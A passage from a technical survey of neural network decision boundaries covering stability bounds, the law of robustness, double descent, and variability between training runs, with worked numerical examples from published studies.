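where N is the number of training examples, r is the length of the shortest input and η is the learning rate. The argument has three steps. Researchers have observed that training often settles where the curvature of the loss is close to 2/η, so a larger learning rate leads to lower curvature. In a two-layer ReLU network, low curvature means that few neurons are active on the average training input. And the number of active neurons at the two ends of a line limits the number of regions along it.

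The theorem assumes this curvature and uses squared loss, which gives the scores fixed targets. It therefore doesn't describe the period in which cross-entropy raises confidence without limit. The factor N also makes the bound very loose for large data sets. It can't be removed in general, since N points on a line with alternating labels need about N regions.

### A straight boundary in feature space

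*The Vanishing Decision Boundary Complexity and the Strong First Component* (Yao, 2022) appears to show that the boundary becomes almost straight by the end of training. Yao trained a 19-layer network on CIFAR-10 and examined how it separated cats from dogs. He took each training image's embedding, the 512 numbers that the network computes just before its final layer, and plotted the images along the two directions in which these embeddings varied most.

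When training accuracy was about 99.5%, the cat and dog images still overlapped on the plot and the boundary was irregular. By the end of training, the two classes formed separate clusters with a nearly straight boundary between them. The direction of greatest variation alone was enough to classify all the training images correctly.

The final layer computes each score as a weighted sum of the 512 numbers plus a constant, so the surface where the cat and dog scores are equal is flat throughout training. The irregular shapes must therefore come from the plot, which assigns each point the average embedding of nearby training images. Training changes where the earlier layers place the images relative to this surface.

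A flat boundary in embedding space can correspond to a very complicated boundary in image space. The circle classifier from earlier is an example if we treat sin(100πx) as its embedding and the multiplication by 40 as its final layer. In the embedding, the boundary is a single point, at an average distance of 0.64 from the data. On the circle, the boundary has 100 points, and the average distance to the nearest one is 0.0025. Converting one distance into the other requires knowing how much the earlier layers stretch small changes to the input.

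Yao's plots show that clean separation of the training images can be misleading. With a learning rate of 0.0001, the training images of cats and dogs were clearly separated, but many test images lay on or across the boundary. Gradually reducing the learning rate from 0.1 produced tighter clusters and fewer test images there.

### When the classes touch

The theorems on clusters assume a wide gap between the classes. *Neuron Block Dynamics for XOR Classification with Zero-Margin* (Braun and Imaizumi, 2026) analyses a problem without one. The inputs are drawn from a d-dimensional Gaussian distribution, and their class depends only on whether the first two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, have the same sign. The correct boundary therefore consists of the two surfaces x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0, and inputs occur arbitrarily close to it. A perfect classifier would still have a class stability of 0.47, because only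 about 1.6% of inputs are within 0.01 of the boundary.

Braun and Imaizumi prove that ordinary training of a two-layer ReLU network can learn this task, using new examples at every step. The neurons sort themselves into four groups of nearly equal strength, whose weights point along the diagonals between the axes. If the groups were exactly equal and the neurons ignored the irrelevant coordinates, the score would be proportional to

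|x₁ − x₂| − |x₁ + x₂|.

The size of this expression is exactly twice the distance to the correct boundary, so the score is a rescaled signed distance and the margin inequality is exact. In this problem, gradient training therefore moves towards a network whose confidence indicates how far away the boundary is.

Confidence is also harder to raise when inputs lie right up to the boundary. If there is a gap between the classes and the network has fitted every label, doubling the scores roughly squares a small loss, so 0.01 becomes 0.0001. Without a gap, doubling the scores of even a perfect classifier only about halves the average loss. Braun and Imaizumi's guarantee for the loss is correspondingly weak. It falls in proportion to 1/√(ln ln d), where d is the number of dimensions, and this factor is 0.69 for 3,072 dimensions and 0.62 for a million.

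Most of the remaining loss comes from inputs close to the boundary. For any fixed distance from the boundary, the probability that the trained network correctly classifies a new input farther away than that approaches 1 as d grows. This result applies only to randomly drawn inputs, so an attacker might still be able to change the prediction by making small changes to many of the d − 2 irrelevant coordinates, which is the kind of attack that works on the clustered data.

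### Where sensitivity concentrates

*Dynamics to decision* (Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki, 2026) examines the conditions under which a network is most sensitive to small input changes at its decision boundary. It treats the layers as successive moments in time and borrows the Lyapunov exponent from the study of chaotic systems, where it measures how fast nearby paths separate. For a network, the exponent is the logarithm of the greatest factor by which the layers stretch a tiny change to the input, divided by the number of layers.

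Their main case has two equally common Gaussian classes with the same spread in every direction. The best possible score under cross-entropy is αr, where r is the signed distance to the boundary and α depends on how far apart the classes are relative to their spread. The slope of this score is α everywhere, so the boundary is no more sensitive than any other place. The corresponding probability, however, has a slope of

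(α/4) sech²(αr/2),

which is greatest at the boundary and falls off on both sides. (The function sech² is 1 at zero and approaches zero for large values.) The concentration comes from converting scores to probabilities.

With α = 2 in the same formula, the probability rises from 0.12 to 0.88 over a distance of 2, and its greatest slope is 0.5. If further training raised confidence by tripling the scores, the probability would rise by the same amount over a distance of 0.67 and its greatest slope would be 1.5, but the boundary would not move. A sharp peak in the sensitivity of the probabilities can therefore indicate large scores, and it is weak evidence of whether the boundary is close to the data.

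The loss function also affects how sensitive the score is to changes in the input. If the network learns the same task by minimising the squared difference between its score and a label of −1 or 1, the best score is tanh(αr/2), which stays between −1 and 1 and is steepest at the boundary. Two networks can therefore have the same boundary but different patterns of sensitivity.

With three classes, the probabilities are not always most sensitive at the decision boundary. Panahi and colleagues prove this for three Gaussian classes at equal distances from one another. Where two classes tie at a probability between 0.333 and 0.379 each, sensitivity is lower on the boundary than just beside it. The third class still has a probability between 0.242 and 0.333 there. Where the two tied classes each have a probability above 0.379, sensitivity is highest on the boundary.

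Hidden layers can be sensitive in places where that sensitivity does not affect the decision. In one example, the greatest stretch in the hidden layer is 1.01 at the boundary and 2.04 at a distance of 1 from it, because a hidden number that the final layer ignores changes rapidly at that distance. In another experiment, a small network learned to classify points from two interlocking crescents. After further ordinary training, 924 of 4,813 test inputs had a greater hidden stretch than the nearest point on the boundary. Adding penalties that concentrate the stretch at the boundary reduced this to 6, with almost the same accuracy. The penalties also kept the scores close to their earlier values, so the result concerns the hidden layers and does not show that the boundary moved away from the data.

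The formulas for probabilities and scores describe a network that is optimal for the whole data distribution. In a small test with 20,000 training examples, a network's boundary was on average only 0.02 from the ideal one. The networks that Frei and colleagues analyse also learn from Gaussian clusters and classify new inputs accurately, yet their boundaries are much closer to the data than necessary. The theory by Panahi and colleagues explains how sensitivity varies around a boundary that training has found, but it can't explain why training produces that boundary instead of a more stable one.

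## Whether larger networks have more stable boundaries

The two-layer networks that Frei and colleagues analyse are fragile however wide they are, but in experiments on images, wider networks tend to have boundaries farther from the data. In theory, this is partly because a network with too few parameters can't fit noisy labels unless its score changes steeply, so a smooth fit requires a large network. The theory doesn't guarantee that every large network is smooth, and for some kinds of data, the average distance to the boundary has a limit that extra parameters can't raise.

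### The law of robustness

Fitting n labels usually takes only about n parameters. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove that fitting them smoothly takes about d times as many, where d is the number of values in each input. With high probability over the training data, every function with p parameters that fits the labels more closely than their noise justifies has a Lipschitz constant of at least the order of

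(ε/σ) × √(nd/p).

Here σ² is the noise level, the average variance of a label given the input. ε is the amount by which the mean squared training error falls below σ². If the labels are −1 and 1 and a random 10% of them are flipped, σ² is 0.36. A function that fits every label has no training error, so ε is also 0.36 and ε/σ is 0.6.

CIFAR-10 has n = 50,000 training images of d = 3,072 numbers each, so nd is about 1.5 × 10⁸. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, √(nd/p) is about 10 for a network with p = 1.5 million parameters and about 1 for a network with 154 million.

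The law assumes isoperimetry, which keeps functions of limited slope close to their average on most inputs. If the slope of f never exceeds L, then

P(|f(x) − average of f| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−dt²/(2cL²)),

where c is a constant that depends on the distribution. It is of order 1 for Gaussian inputs and for points spread evenly over a sphere, provided the inputs are scaled to a typical length of about 1.

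### Why a smooth function can't follow random labels

Suppose we choose a function with L = 10 before drawing the training data, and let d = 3,072 and c = 1. To fit labels of −1 and 1, the function must output both values. They are 2 apart, so at least one of them, say −1, is 1 or more away from the function's average. By the inequality, the probability that the function outputs −1 at a random input is at most 2 exp(−15.36), or about 4 in 10 million.

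If we draw 50,000 inputs and label them at random, about 25,000 get the label −1. To fit the labels, the function must output its rare value at every one of those 25,000 inputs, which has probability at most about e^(−367,000).

With L = 10, a collection of functions must have about e^(367,000) members before it is likely to contain one that fits. The number of noticeably different functions that p parameters can produce grows roughly as e^p, apart from logarithmic factors in the exponent, so 367,000 is a rough minimum parameter count. Making the function ten times smoother, by lowering L to 1, raises that minimum about a hundredfold, to about 38 million.

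Real labels are only partly random, so in the full proof Bubeck and Sellke split each label into a part that the input predicts and a part that is noise. They show that a function's training error can't fall below the noise level unless its outputs correlate with the noise, and then apply the same counting argument to that correlation.

The law is close to the best possible for points on a sphere. In high dimensions, random points on a sphere of radius 1 almost certainly all lie at least 1 apart. It is therefore possible to centre a smooth bump on each training input, give it the sign of that input's label, and add up the bumps. Storing the centres and labels takes n(d + 1) numbers, and the slope of the resulting function stays moderate whatever the labels are. Projecting the inputs onto fewer dimensions first saves parameters but makes the function steeper, at the rate the law predicts.

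### Conditions and exceptions

The law requires a limit on the size of the weights, because a single weight with unlimited digits could encode many different functions. Bubeck and Sellke construct a three-layer network that violates the law in this way, using an activation function too complicated for them to describe explicitly.

The law still applies to a small network trained to imitate a large one, because the small network still has few parameters. The law covers only functions that fit some of the noise, so it doesn't apply if training stops when the training error reaches the noise level.

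The theorem also requires a lot of data. With the constants in the proof, a 95% guarantee for a single isoperimetric distribution requires nε² to be at least about 50,750. Since ε is below 1, the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10 are too few. Constants in such proofs are usually loose, so the trade-off may well hold for smaller data sets, but the theorem doesn't establish that.

Without isoperimetry, the known requirement is much weaker. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) gives a lower bound of order √(n/p) for the Lipschitz constant under any distribution, and notes that a smooth fit may then need only a number of parameters proportional to n. For CIFAR-10, that would be on the order of 50,000 parameters instead of 154 million. *Does Order Matter* (2026) lists later extensions, including one by Das and colleagues from squared error to common classification losses. It also mentions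 a lower bound of order n^(1/d) for inputs in a bounded region. With 50,000 examples, n^(1/d) is 1.004 in 3,072 dimensions and 2.9 in ten, so this bound matters only if the data have few dimensions.

### How many parameters real images might need

Photographs probably vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels, and the relevant d might be this smaller effective dimension. Bubeck and Sellke cite estimates slightly above 10 for MNIST and about 40 for ImageNet. If CIFAR-10 also had an effective dimension of 40, nd would fall from 154 million to 2 million.

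They compare the law with an adversarial training experiment that Madry and colleagues published in 2018. The experiment measured robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly throughout a small neighbourhood around each image. On MNIST, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. For an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the law predicts that a smooth fit needs between 1 and 10 million parameters. This is closer to the experiment's results than the roughly 60,000 given by the rule of one parameter per label.

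The same reasoning gives 10 to 100 billion parameters for ImageNet. Networks trained for robustness on ImageNet by 2021 had between 100 million and 1 billion, and Bubeck and Sellke suggest that these networks may have been too small. They call the comparison "highly speculative". The law concerns training error and the Lipschitz constant, whereas the experiment measured accuracy on new images under attacks that could change each pixel only by a limited amount. Uncertainty about the effective dimension could also change the prediction by a factor of ten.

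Madry and colleagues used adversarial training as well as large networks. View 2 would predict their result if size makes stable boundaries possible and a suitable training method then produces them.

### From smooth scores to stable classifiers

A classifier has no finite Lipschitz constant, so the law of robustness doesn't apply to its predicted classes. Von Berg and colleagues replace smoothness with class stability. They consider a finite collection of two-class classifiers and let p be the natural logarithm of the number of classifiers in it. Their result requires p to be at least n. A network stored with 16-bit weights belongs to such a collection, whose p is at most about 11 times the number of weights.

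Suppose even the best classifier in the collection gets at least a share ε of new inputs wrong, because some labels are noisy or because the collection can't represent the true classes. If there are enough training examples, then with high probability every classifier whose training error is at least ε below that best error has a class stability smaller than the larger of these two numbers:

(3K/ε) × √(cp/(nd)) and √((8c/d) × ln(6K/ε)).

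K is an unspecified constant. Only the first number grows with p. Without the factor 3K/ε, the first number for CIFAR-10 is 0.018√c when p equals n, 0.1√c when p is 1.5 million, and √c when p is 154 million. A classifier that fits noisy labels with p close to n must therefore be unstable, and a class stability of order √c requires p of order nd.

The proof turns a stable classifier into a smooth function. If an input's margin is at least half the class stability S, the label can change by 2 only over a distance of at least S/2, so on such inputs the classifier behaves like a function with a slope of at most 4/S. Few inputs have smaller margins when S is large, because the margin has a slope of at most 1 and stays close to its average. The counting argument of Bubeck and Sellke then applies to the smooth function.

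For networks with continuously adjustable weights, von Berg and colleagues prove a similar bound on normalised co-stability. Normalised co-stability is only a lower bound on class stability, so class stability could still be high when normalised co-stability is low.

### A ceiling that size can't raise

Isoperimetry also limits class stability regardless of parameters or training labels. Let r(x) be the signed distance from an input x to the boundary, positive in one class and negative in the other. Its slope never exceeds 1, so the concentration inequality applies with L = 1.

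Suppose the classifier puts half of all inputs in each class, and let m be the average of r. If m is positive, the half of the inputs with negative r all lie at least m below the average. The inequality allows this only if

½ ≤ 2 exp(−dm²/(2c)),

which means that m is at most 1.67√(c/d). If m is negative, swapping the classes gives the same limit on its size. Adding up the inequality over all values of t shows that r differs from its average by at most 1.78√(c/d) on average. Since |r| is never more than |m| + |r − m|,

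S(f) ≤ 3.44 √(c/d).

The bound doesn't include the number of parameters. For Gaussian inputs, √(c/d) is the standard deviation of each coordinate. A flat boundary through the centre of the data has a class stability of 0.80 standard deviations and needs only d + 1 parameters. No balanced classifier of any size can be more than about 4.3 times as stable as this flat boundary.

In this setting, the bound by von Berg and colleagues doesn't lower the ceiling, because the second of its two numbers is higher than 3.44√(c/d) at ε = 0.1 unless K is below about 0.07. They point out that their bound on how well a collection can follow random labels improves on the standard one once class stability exceeds √(c/d). They call this requirement mild in high dimensions, but it is demanding for a balanced classifier on a single isoperimetric distribution, because the classifier's class stability is at most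 3.44√(c/d).

Only a very lopsided classifier can do much better. For example, if inputs lie on a sphere of radius 1 and have random labels, a classifier can fit every training label by returning −1 only in a tiny ball around each training input labelled −1. Its class stability is above 1 because new inputs lie about 1.4 from nearly all of these balls, but it gives almost every new input the same class. If the rarer class makes up 10% of inputs, the factor in the ceiling rises only from 3.44 to 4.2. To reach a class stability of 1 with d = 3,072 and c = 1, the rarer class would have to make up less than one in 10⁶⁰⁰ inputs.

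Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022), in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, prove a related lemma for images made of random pixels. If a network's output lies between 0 and 1 and changes by at most 0.18 per unit of distance, then by their formula the output is within 0.2 of its median on more than 99.9% of random images of 3,072 numbers. They also shuffled the pixels of CIFAR-10 photographs, plotted the predicted classes around the shuffled images, and saw large uniform regions with few features.

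### Why clusters change the picture

Photographs of ten kinds of object are unlikely to resemble a single Gaussian distribution. Bubeck and Sellke therefore prove their law for mixtures, in which each input comes from one of several isoperimetric distributions. Von Berg and colleagues state that their framework also extends to mixtures. In a mixture, a classifier can be balanced overall while giving nearly the same answer throughout each component, so the ceiling no longer applies to the data as a whole.

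Suppose two classes each form a Gaussian cluster in 3,072 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in every coordinate and centres 2 apart. A flat boundary halfway between the centres has a class stability of about 1. For a single cluster with this spread, class stability could be at most 0.34.

If a random 10% of 50,000 training labels are flipped, a classifier can keep the flat boundary and add a tiny ball of the other class around each of the 5,000 mislabelled inputs. Two inputs from the same cluster typically lie about 7.8 apart, so these balls are far from most new inputs. The classifier fits every training label, still classifies nearly all new inputs correctly, and has a class stability of about 1. Storing the 5,000 exceptions takes about 15 million numbers. In this example, extra parameters let the classifier fit wrong labels without moving the main boundary.

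The number of components can't be large, though. With ImageNet's 14 million images, ε = 0.1 and a 95% guarantee, Bubeck and Sellke's constants allow at most two. It is still unknown whether real images resemble such a mixture, and von Berg and colleagues recommend testing this.

### Enough parameters don't guarantee stability

A large network can reproduce any smaller network's boundary if its extra weights are zero. Zhang and colleagues' construction for fitting arbitrary labels needs about 103,000 weights for CIFAR-10 and has a very unstable boundary. Adding a billion weights set to zero would satisfy the law's requirement without moving that boundary. Whether size helps in practice therefore depends on which boundary training produces.

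Von Berg and colleagues cite mixed results on this question from Bombari and colleagues' *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness* (2023). Overparameterisation is enough for a smooth fit in the neural tangent kernel regime, where a network is so wide that its weights barely move during training and it behaves almost like a linear model. It is not enough in a random features model, where the first layer keeps its random starting values and training adjusts only the last layer. Both results concern regression, and von Berg and colleagues leave the question open for classifiers.

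### Measuring stability at different widths

Von Berg and colleagues trained fully connected networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with four or eight hidden layers and between 128 and 2,048 neurons per layer. They also trained convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, on CIFAR-10. They trained each network until it classified at least 99% of the training images correctly, and repeated every run with five random seeds.

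On CIFAR-10, class stability rose with width in both types of network, and normalised co-stability also rose in the fully connected ones. The table compares the size of the eight-layer networks with nd. It omits the narrowest network because that network did not reach 99% training accuracy within 400 passes through the data.

| Neurons per layer | Parameters | Share of nd | √(p/(nd)) |
|---|---|---|---|
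| 256 | 1.2 million | 0.8% | 0.09 |
| 512 | 3.4 million | 2.2% | 0.15 |
| 1,024 | 10.5 million | 6.8% | 0.26 |
| 2,048 | 35.7 million | 23% | 0.48 |

Even the widest network has fewer than nd/4 parameters, counting each pixel as a dimension. The increase in stability is compatible with the theorem but doesn't confirm it, because the theorem gives only an upper limit and would also hold if stability had stayed flat.

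Stability levelled off in the wider networks. Von Berg and colleagues expect this, because even an ideal classifier has finite class stability, and a classifier can exceed it only by making more mistakes. But the fully connected networks were far from ideal on CIFAR-10, with a test accuracy of about 50%. The researchers suggest that stability levels off near that of the best classifier this kind of network can learn. The low accuracy also affects what the measurements mean, since about half of the distances in the average are for misclassified images.

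Among eight-layer networks trained to 99% accuracy on MNIST, stability fell as width increased from the smallest sizes, contrary to the trend. The narrow networks needed up to seven passes through the data to reach that accuracy, and the widest needed only two. When every network trained for seven passes, stability rose with width throughout. Training time therefore affects class stability as well as confidence, at least early on. Since the wider networks had less training in the original comparison, longer training can't explain why wider networks are more stable on MNIST.

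In another test, the researchers increased the width to 16,384, which gives a network about 1.9 billion parameters, or 40 times nd for MNIST. Stability again increased with size once the networks were wide enough to need similar training times.

Because these measurements come from attacks, they can overstate the distance to the boundary. They can also understate it, because the researchers recorded 2.0 whenever every attack up to that distance failed. The researchers therefore call their figures conservative lower bounds, but that description fits only the cases where every attack failed, which were under 10% of the total and occurred mainly in the largest networks. If wider networks were harder to attack for some reason other than a more distant boundary, they would look more stable than they are.

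That concern is greatest for a variant with step activations, whose neurons switch between two fixed outputs. The stability of these networks on MNIST also increased with width, which suggests that the trend doesn't require a smooth score. But the two attacks the researchers name, DeepFool and projected gradient descent, follow the slope of the score, which is zero almost everywhere in these networks. The attacks could easily miss a nearby boundary unless someone adapted them.

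### When the trend breaks down

The trend did not hold on some artificial data. Von Berg and colleagues drew Gaussian inputs with 784 coordinates, assigned classes by a linear rule, and trained four-layer networks over the same range of widths. When the variance of the inputs was small, stability rose with width and then levelled off. When the variance was large, stability rose and fell irregularly and was lower in the widest networks. They interpret this as a sign that larger networks are more stable only when the data are concentrated enough for c to stay of order 1.

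Scaling could also explain the change in behaviour. Multiplying every Gaussian input by 10 multiplies the variance and c by 100. It also multiplies every distance by 10, including the class stability of a classifier stretched to match. Both sides of the theorem's inequality grow by the same factor, so the theorem is no weaker for high-variance data. If the linear rule passes through the centre of the data, the classification problem is also the same apart from its units. The change would then have to come from training, which uses starting weights and a learning rate suited to inputs of a particular size, or from the attacks, whose distances would need rescaling too. The experiment shows that width doesn't always help, but it is weak evidence that isoperimetry is the reason. The researchers say that confirming the pattern would require testing more widths and more complex data.

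### Fragmented boundaries near the interpolation threshold

The interpolation threshold is the smallest network size at which training fits every label. Test error often peaks around this size and falls again in larger networks, a pattern called double descent. To examine the decision boundary around the threshold, Somepalli and colleagues trained 18-layer ResNets of different widths on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 passes through the data, once with the original labels and once with 20% of the labels replaced by wrong ones. They plotted the predicted class across planes, each passing through three correctly labelled training images.

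With the wrong labels included, the networks went through the following stages, where k is the number of filters that sets the width:

| Width k | Fit to the three images | Decision regions |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | One of three correct, with low confidence | Too simple to fit the data |
| 10 | All three correct | Chaotic, in many small pieces |
| 20 | Mostly past the threshold's effects | Smoother, with less fragmentation |
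| 64 (standard) | Confident predictions | Smooth |

With the original labels, a network of width 4 already fitted all three images confidently, and the boundaries changed little in wider networks. Fragmentation therefore appeared when the network had just enough capacity to fit wrong labels, not in small networks generally. A wider network can fit the same wrong labels and leave the regions around correctly labelled images largely intact, much like the classifier with tiny balls in the two-cluster example.

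The recovery occurs well below nd. A standard ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, and the number grows roughly with the square of the width, so the network at k = 20 has about 1 million, or less than 1% of nd. The law of robustness doesn't predict a sharp change at this size. The plots, like region counts along lines, are a limited test of stability, because a plane through three photographs rarely contains the direction in which the boundary is closest.

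### How the slope of the score depends on width

In *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent*, Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman (2023) measured how steeply the scores change in networks of different widths. For each training image, they computed the greatest rate at which a small change to the image can alter the scores, then took the root mean square over all the images. They call this the empirical Lipschitz constant, although it is a typical slope near the data and only a lower bound on the true constant.

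The slope increased with width up to the interpolation threshold, then decreased. This happened in convolutional networks and ResNets on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with up to 20% of labels randomised, and in vision transformers on CIFAR-10. The convolutional networks and ResNets had no weight penalties or other explicit regularisers. The pattern was the same on test images and on random noise. The layer-by-layer upper bound on the true Lipschitz constant also peaked near the threshold.

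The course of training suggests a reason. Networks well below the threshold stopped improving early, and their slopes stopped growing. Those near the threshold needed long training to fit every label, and their slopes kept growing as they trained. Much wider networks fitted the labels quickly, and their slopes then grew only slowly. Their weights also ended up closer to their starting values, relative to the size of those values. Gamba and colleagues conclude that a wide network starts out computing a very flat function and can fit the data while staying close to that initial state.

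A smaller slope moves the boundary away only if the score margin doesn't shrink with it. Gamba and colleagues did not measure distances to the boundary, so their results are indirect evidence about class stability. Von Berg and colleagues report an increase in normalised co-stability, which is more relevant because this measure compares the margin with the slope. They also cite several studies, including Khromov and Singh (2024), in which smaller Lipschitz constants tend to accompany better generalisation, in some cases with a double-descent pattern.

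The threshold's location depends on how the networks are trained. When Gamba and colleagues trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 with 20% noisy labels, the threshold was at a width of 5. Somepalli and colleagues used the same type of network and share of noise, but a different optimiser and randomly altered training images, and their threshold was near 10. Two networks of equal size can therefore be on opposite sides of the peak.

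### Networks of fixed size

Bastounis and colleagues start with any fixed architecture and prove that some problems make every accurate network with that architecture unstable. Like the law of robustness, their theorem implies that a designer must consider the data when choosing a network's size. Their proof depends on a specially constructed family of problems, whereas the law of robustness covers any sufficiently concentrated data with noisy labels.

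The theorem requires more examples for larger networks, so it no longer applies to a fixed data set once the network is large enough. If the unspecified constant in its condition were 1, CIFAR-10's 60,000 training and test images would be enough to guarantee an unstable example for a network with one hidden layer only if it had at most about 1,530 neurons.

The theorem no longer rules out stability in larger networks, but it doesn't show that they are stable. It also gives no reason to prefer adding parameters over changing the architecture in some other way. Min and Vidal's activation function, for example, is meant to improve stability without making the network wider.

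### Language models as classifiers

Von Berg and colleagues suggest that their framework suits transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Transformers rely on self-attention, which combines information from different positions in a text and in general has no finite Lipschitz constant. Class stability doesn't need one, but their theorem for continuously adjustable weights assumes scores with a finite Lipschitz constant, so only their theorem for finite collections can apply to an unrestricted transformer. The sharper form of that theorem also assumes that a continuous path connects any two inputs. No such path exists between two sentences, because text consists of separate words or word fragments. One would have to define distance between the numerical vectors that represent the text, and a small step from one of these vectors may not correspond to any text.

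They also suggest that overparameterisation may help explain why large language models generalise well, since these models can reach almost zero training loss. But under their theorem, the ability to fit the data isn't enough for high stability. They note that, according to scaling laws, model size and the amount of training data should be kept in balance. If parameters grow only in proportion to examples, p stays of order n, and the theorem rules out a class stability much above √(c/d) for any model that fits noise. Their experiments covered only images and Gaussian data, so they don't show whether stability increases with size in language models.

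A language model can also classify a new input without further training, using a few labelled examples in the prompt. This is called in-context learning. Zhao, Nguyen and Grover (2024), in *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-Context Learning in Large Language Models*, found that the resulting boundaries are often irregular on simple two-class tasks, even when a straight line would separate the classes.

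The laws of robustness don't apply directly to in-context learning. They are based on counting the functions that training can choose from when it adjusts the weights to fit n labels. During in-context learning the weights stay fixed, and the boundary depends on the examples in the prompt. A model with a trillion parameters and a prompt of 50 examples is not overparameterised in the sense of the theorem, because none of those parameters adapts to the 50 labels. A larger model might still have learned a better way to turn examples into a boundary during training, but the number of parameters alone gives no reason to expect this.

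## Whether retrained networks draw the same boundary

Two runs of the same training recipe usually reach almost the same accuracy but give different answers on some inputs. The share of inputs on which they differ, called churn, is about 5% for good networks on CIFAR-10, close to the error rate of either network. *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks* (2023) describes churn as the region between two decision boundaries. It also proposes comparing the gaps between class scores in each run, because churn misses inputs where the runs agree but one of them is close to a tie.

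### What differs between two runs

Training usually starts from random weights and uses images in random order, with random changes such as flips or shifts. Hardware can add tiny rounding differences. Earlier studies differed on whether the starting weights or the order of the data matters more.

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, gave each of the three random choices its own seed so he could vary one and fix the others. After four passes through CIFAR-10, varying only the starting weights produced a standard deviation in test accuracy of 0.38 percentage points, compared with 0.45 when all three varied. After 64 passes, the figures were 0.158 and 0.160, a difference that was not statistically significant even with 4,000 runs. In long training, varying any one of the three produces the full variation, which may be why the earlier studies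 ranked them differently.

Much smaller changes also cause churn. Jordan multiplied a single randomly chosen weight by 1.001 before training and kept everything else the same. After 128 passes, the altered and unaltered networks disagreed on 5.14% of test images, while networks with entirely different seeds disagreed on 5.19%. Changing only the numerical precision of the first training step had a similar effect. Fixing the seeds therefore removes churn only if every calculation is also identical.

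A churn of 5.19% is about 519 of the 10,000 test images. Accuracy varies far less. In 60,000 runs of 64 passes each, it averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points. Longer training doesn't remove this variation. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* reports that CIFAR-10 networks showed similar variation in performance at training lengths from 50 to 2,000 passes.

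### The butterfly effect

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) tested when during training a small change matters. They trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 up to a chosen point, made two copies, and slightly changed the weights of one. They then trained both copies to the end on the same randomly altered images in the same order, so any difference between the finished networks came from the change in weights.

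At the start of training, changing the weights by 0.01% of their scale made the copies diverge, and so did changing a single weight. The same changes had much less effect 0.5% of the way through training, at about step 125 of 25,000. After the halfway point, only changes as large as 10% of the starting scale had a measurable effect.

They measured divergence mainly by the loss barrier. Each point on the straight line between the two copies' final weights defines a network with its own training loss. The barrier is the largest amount by which this loss exceeds a weighted average of the losses at the two ends. It is close to zero if both copies have settled in the same valley of the loss.

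Two networks can have a barrier between them even when they compute the same function, because their neurons may be in a different order. Kwok and colleagues reordered one copy's neurons to match the other's as closely as they could, and the barriers did not fall. A better matching method might lower them. However, the outputs of the copies' last block of layers also differed more after earlier and larger changes, which suggests that the copies had learned different functions.

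Networks with no barrier between them can still differ on individual examples, so barriers don't measure how many predictions change. Jordan's figure of 5.14% does, though for a different network.

Trained networks are much less sensitive to changes in their weights. Jordan notes that one can typically change all the weights of a trained network by more than 0.1% without losing accuracy. As the margin inequality for weights showed, a large score margin can protect a trained network's predictions against small weight changes. It does not protect them against a change made before training, because training amplifies the change.

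The amplification doesn't follow the simplest model of chaos, because neither the barriers nor the distance between the two sets of weights grew exponentially. Using a wider, shallower network or increasing the learning rate more slowly at first reduced the barriers, but doing both did not eliminate them for changes made at the start.

Networks pre-trained on another task were orders of magnitude more stable, but more pre-training did not always help. On two language tasks, a BERT model pre-trained for 2 million steps had larger barriers than versions pre-trained for 20,000 or 200,000 steps.

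### Boundary variability and test error

Lei, He and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Deep Learning via Decision Boundary*, define the boundary variability of a training recipe as

AV = P(f(x) ≠ f′(x)),

where f and f′ are classifiers from two independent runs and x is a random input from the data distribution. This is the churn averaged over all pairs of runs. They estimated it on 100,000 synthetic images from a generator, so their figures depend on how well those images represent real ones.

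One study trained ten 18-layer ResNets for each setting and measured boundary variability after every pass through the data. Variability fell during training, along a curve very similar to that of the test error. Increasing the training set from 2,000 to 50,000 images also lowered both variability and test error.

With 20% of the labels wrong, variability fell, rose and fell again as training continued. Lei and colleagues suggest that fitting the wrong labels disturbs the boundary at first and that the disturbance later weakens. In plots by Somepalli and colleagues, the boundaries fragmented and recovered in a similar way, but as the network became wider rather than as training continued.

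A more reproducible boundary is not necessarily farther from the data. Lei and colleagues cite Mickisch and colleagues' finding that the distance from the data to the boundary keeps shrinking during training. If both findings hold for the same networks, the boundary becomes more reproducible while it moves closer to the data. The distance may not shrink in all networks, since von Berg and colleagues' wide MNIST networks seem to have become more stable over their first few passes.

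Adversarial training can make a network harder to fool and yet less reproducible. It aims to push the decision boundary away from the training inputs, but in experiments by Lei and colleagues, it made the boundary vary more between training runs and lowered test accuracy, compared with ordinary training.

They also prove that the average test error is at least 1 − √(1 − AV), which is 2.53% for a variability of 5%. A simpler argument gives nearly the same bound: when two runs disagree, at least one is wrong, so their average error is at least half the rate at which they disagree, or 2.5%. Neither argument gives an upper limit on the error. A recipe that always predicts "cat" has no variability, but it is wrong on 90% of CIFAR-10. The close match between the two curves therefore needs another explanation.

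### Why disagreement can equal test error

Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found that networks from two training runs disagree with each other about as often as either one is wrong. The table gives their averages for 18-layer ResNets trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images.

| What differed between runs | Test error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 33.7% | 30.7% |
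| Order of the training images | 33.5% | 30.2% |
| Training images | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Training images and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |

As noted earlier, equal accuracy alone doesn't fix the disagreement, which could be anywhere from zero to twice the error rate.

The explanation is the calibration of the runs' votes, rather than of any single network's probabilities. Suppose there are two classes, A and B, and let q be the share of runs that assign a given input to A. The votes are calibrated if, among all inputs with the same q, a share q belong to A. For example, if 90% of runs vote for A on each of 1,000 inputs, then 900 of those inputs should belong to A.

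Now take all the inputs with one value of q. Two independent runs disagree on such an input if the first answers A and the second B, or the reverse. The probability is

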